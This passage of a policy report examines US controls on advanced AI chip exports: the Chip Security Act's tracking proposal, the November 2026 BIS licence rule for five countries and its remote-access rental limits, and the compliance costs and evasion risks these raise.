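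The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, summarizing an interview in MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because the timing method needs only a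 signed reply and an accurate clock, though he has an interest in the bill's success.

Cost and security are more serious objections. Makers would have to maintain the software and keys for years, and some data centers keep their machines off the public internet for good reasons. Any new function that responds to outside signals also gives attackers another possible way in. A server still in its crate cannot respond, so new hardware would need a deadline for its first reply.

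Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" on-site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports this objection.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The new US licence requirement adds a check before the servers leave. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips, and servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter reports the transaction.

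The rule is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented on it. It has been in force since November 19, 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Shipments already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

A second part of the rule covers data centers anywhere that rent computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had not treated such rental as an export since 2009. A covert buyer could therefore have left the servers in Malaysia and used them over the internet. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February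 17, 2027, to get a licence. The text applies this period only to these existing services, although Garekar describes it as the delay before the whole rule starts.

The rental restriction applies when the accelerators serving such customers have a total processing performance above 12 million. Each H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The order for 10,000 (1,250 servers) would be about thirteen times the limit, and the order for 100 (13 servers) would be far below it. The licence requirement for the five countries does not depend on that limit, so it can apply to either order.

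Compliance efforts have already held up honest buyers. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If a company planned to rent out 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each and expected customers to use them 60% of the time, a 60-day delay would cost it about $26 million in income.

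Supporters think the rule is worth the burden. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as a way to close gaps that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Singapore's government was more cautious, saying it was studying the details and did not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

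Garekar describes a two-tier system in Singapore, where local operators need licences and American cloud companies do not. The exemption reduces the number of applications, but it gives companies a reason to lie about who owns them. When a company claims to have a US parent, banks and exporters should therefore confirm this with the parent. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal could be challenged.

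BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or add licence requirements. That could encourage the five governments to compare their import and export records. It could also push covert buyers toward countries the rule does not name, where an order may still need no licence.

For the Malaysian order, a US official would see the company's claims in the licence application while the servers were still in California. If the official read only the end-use statement and the forged lease, the application would be one more check on the same documents. The official could make an independent check before approving the shipment by calling the electricity company about 12.5 megawatts.
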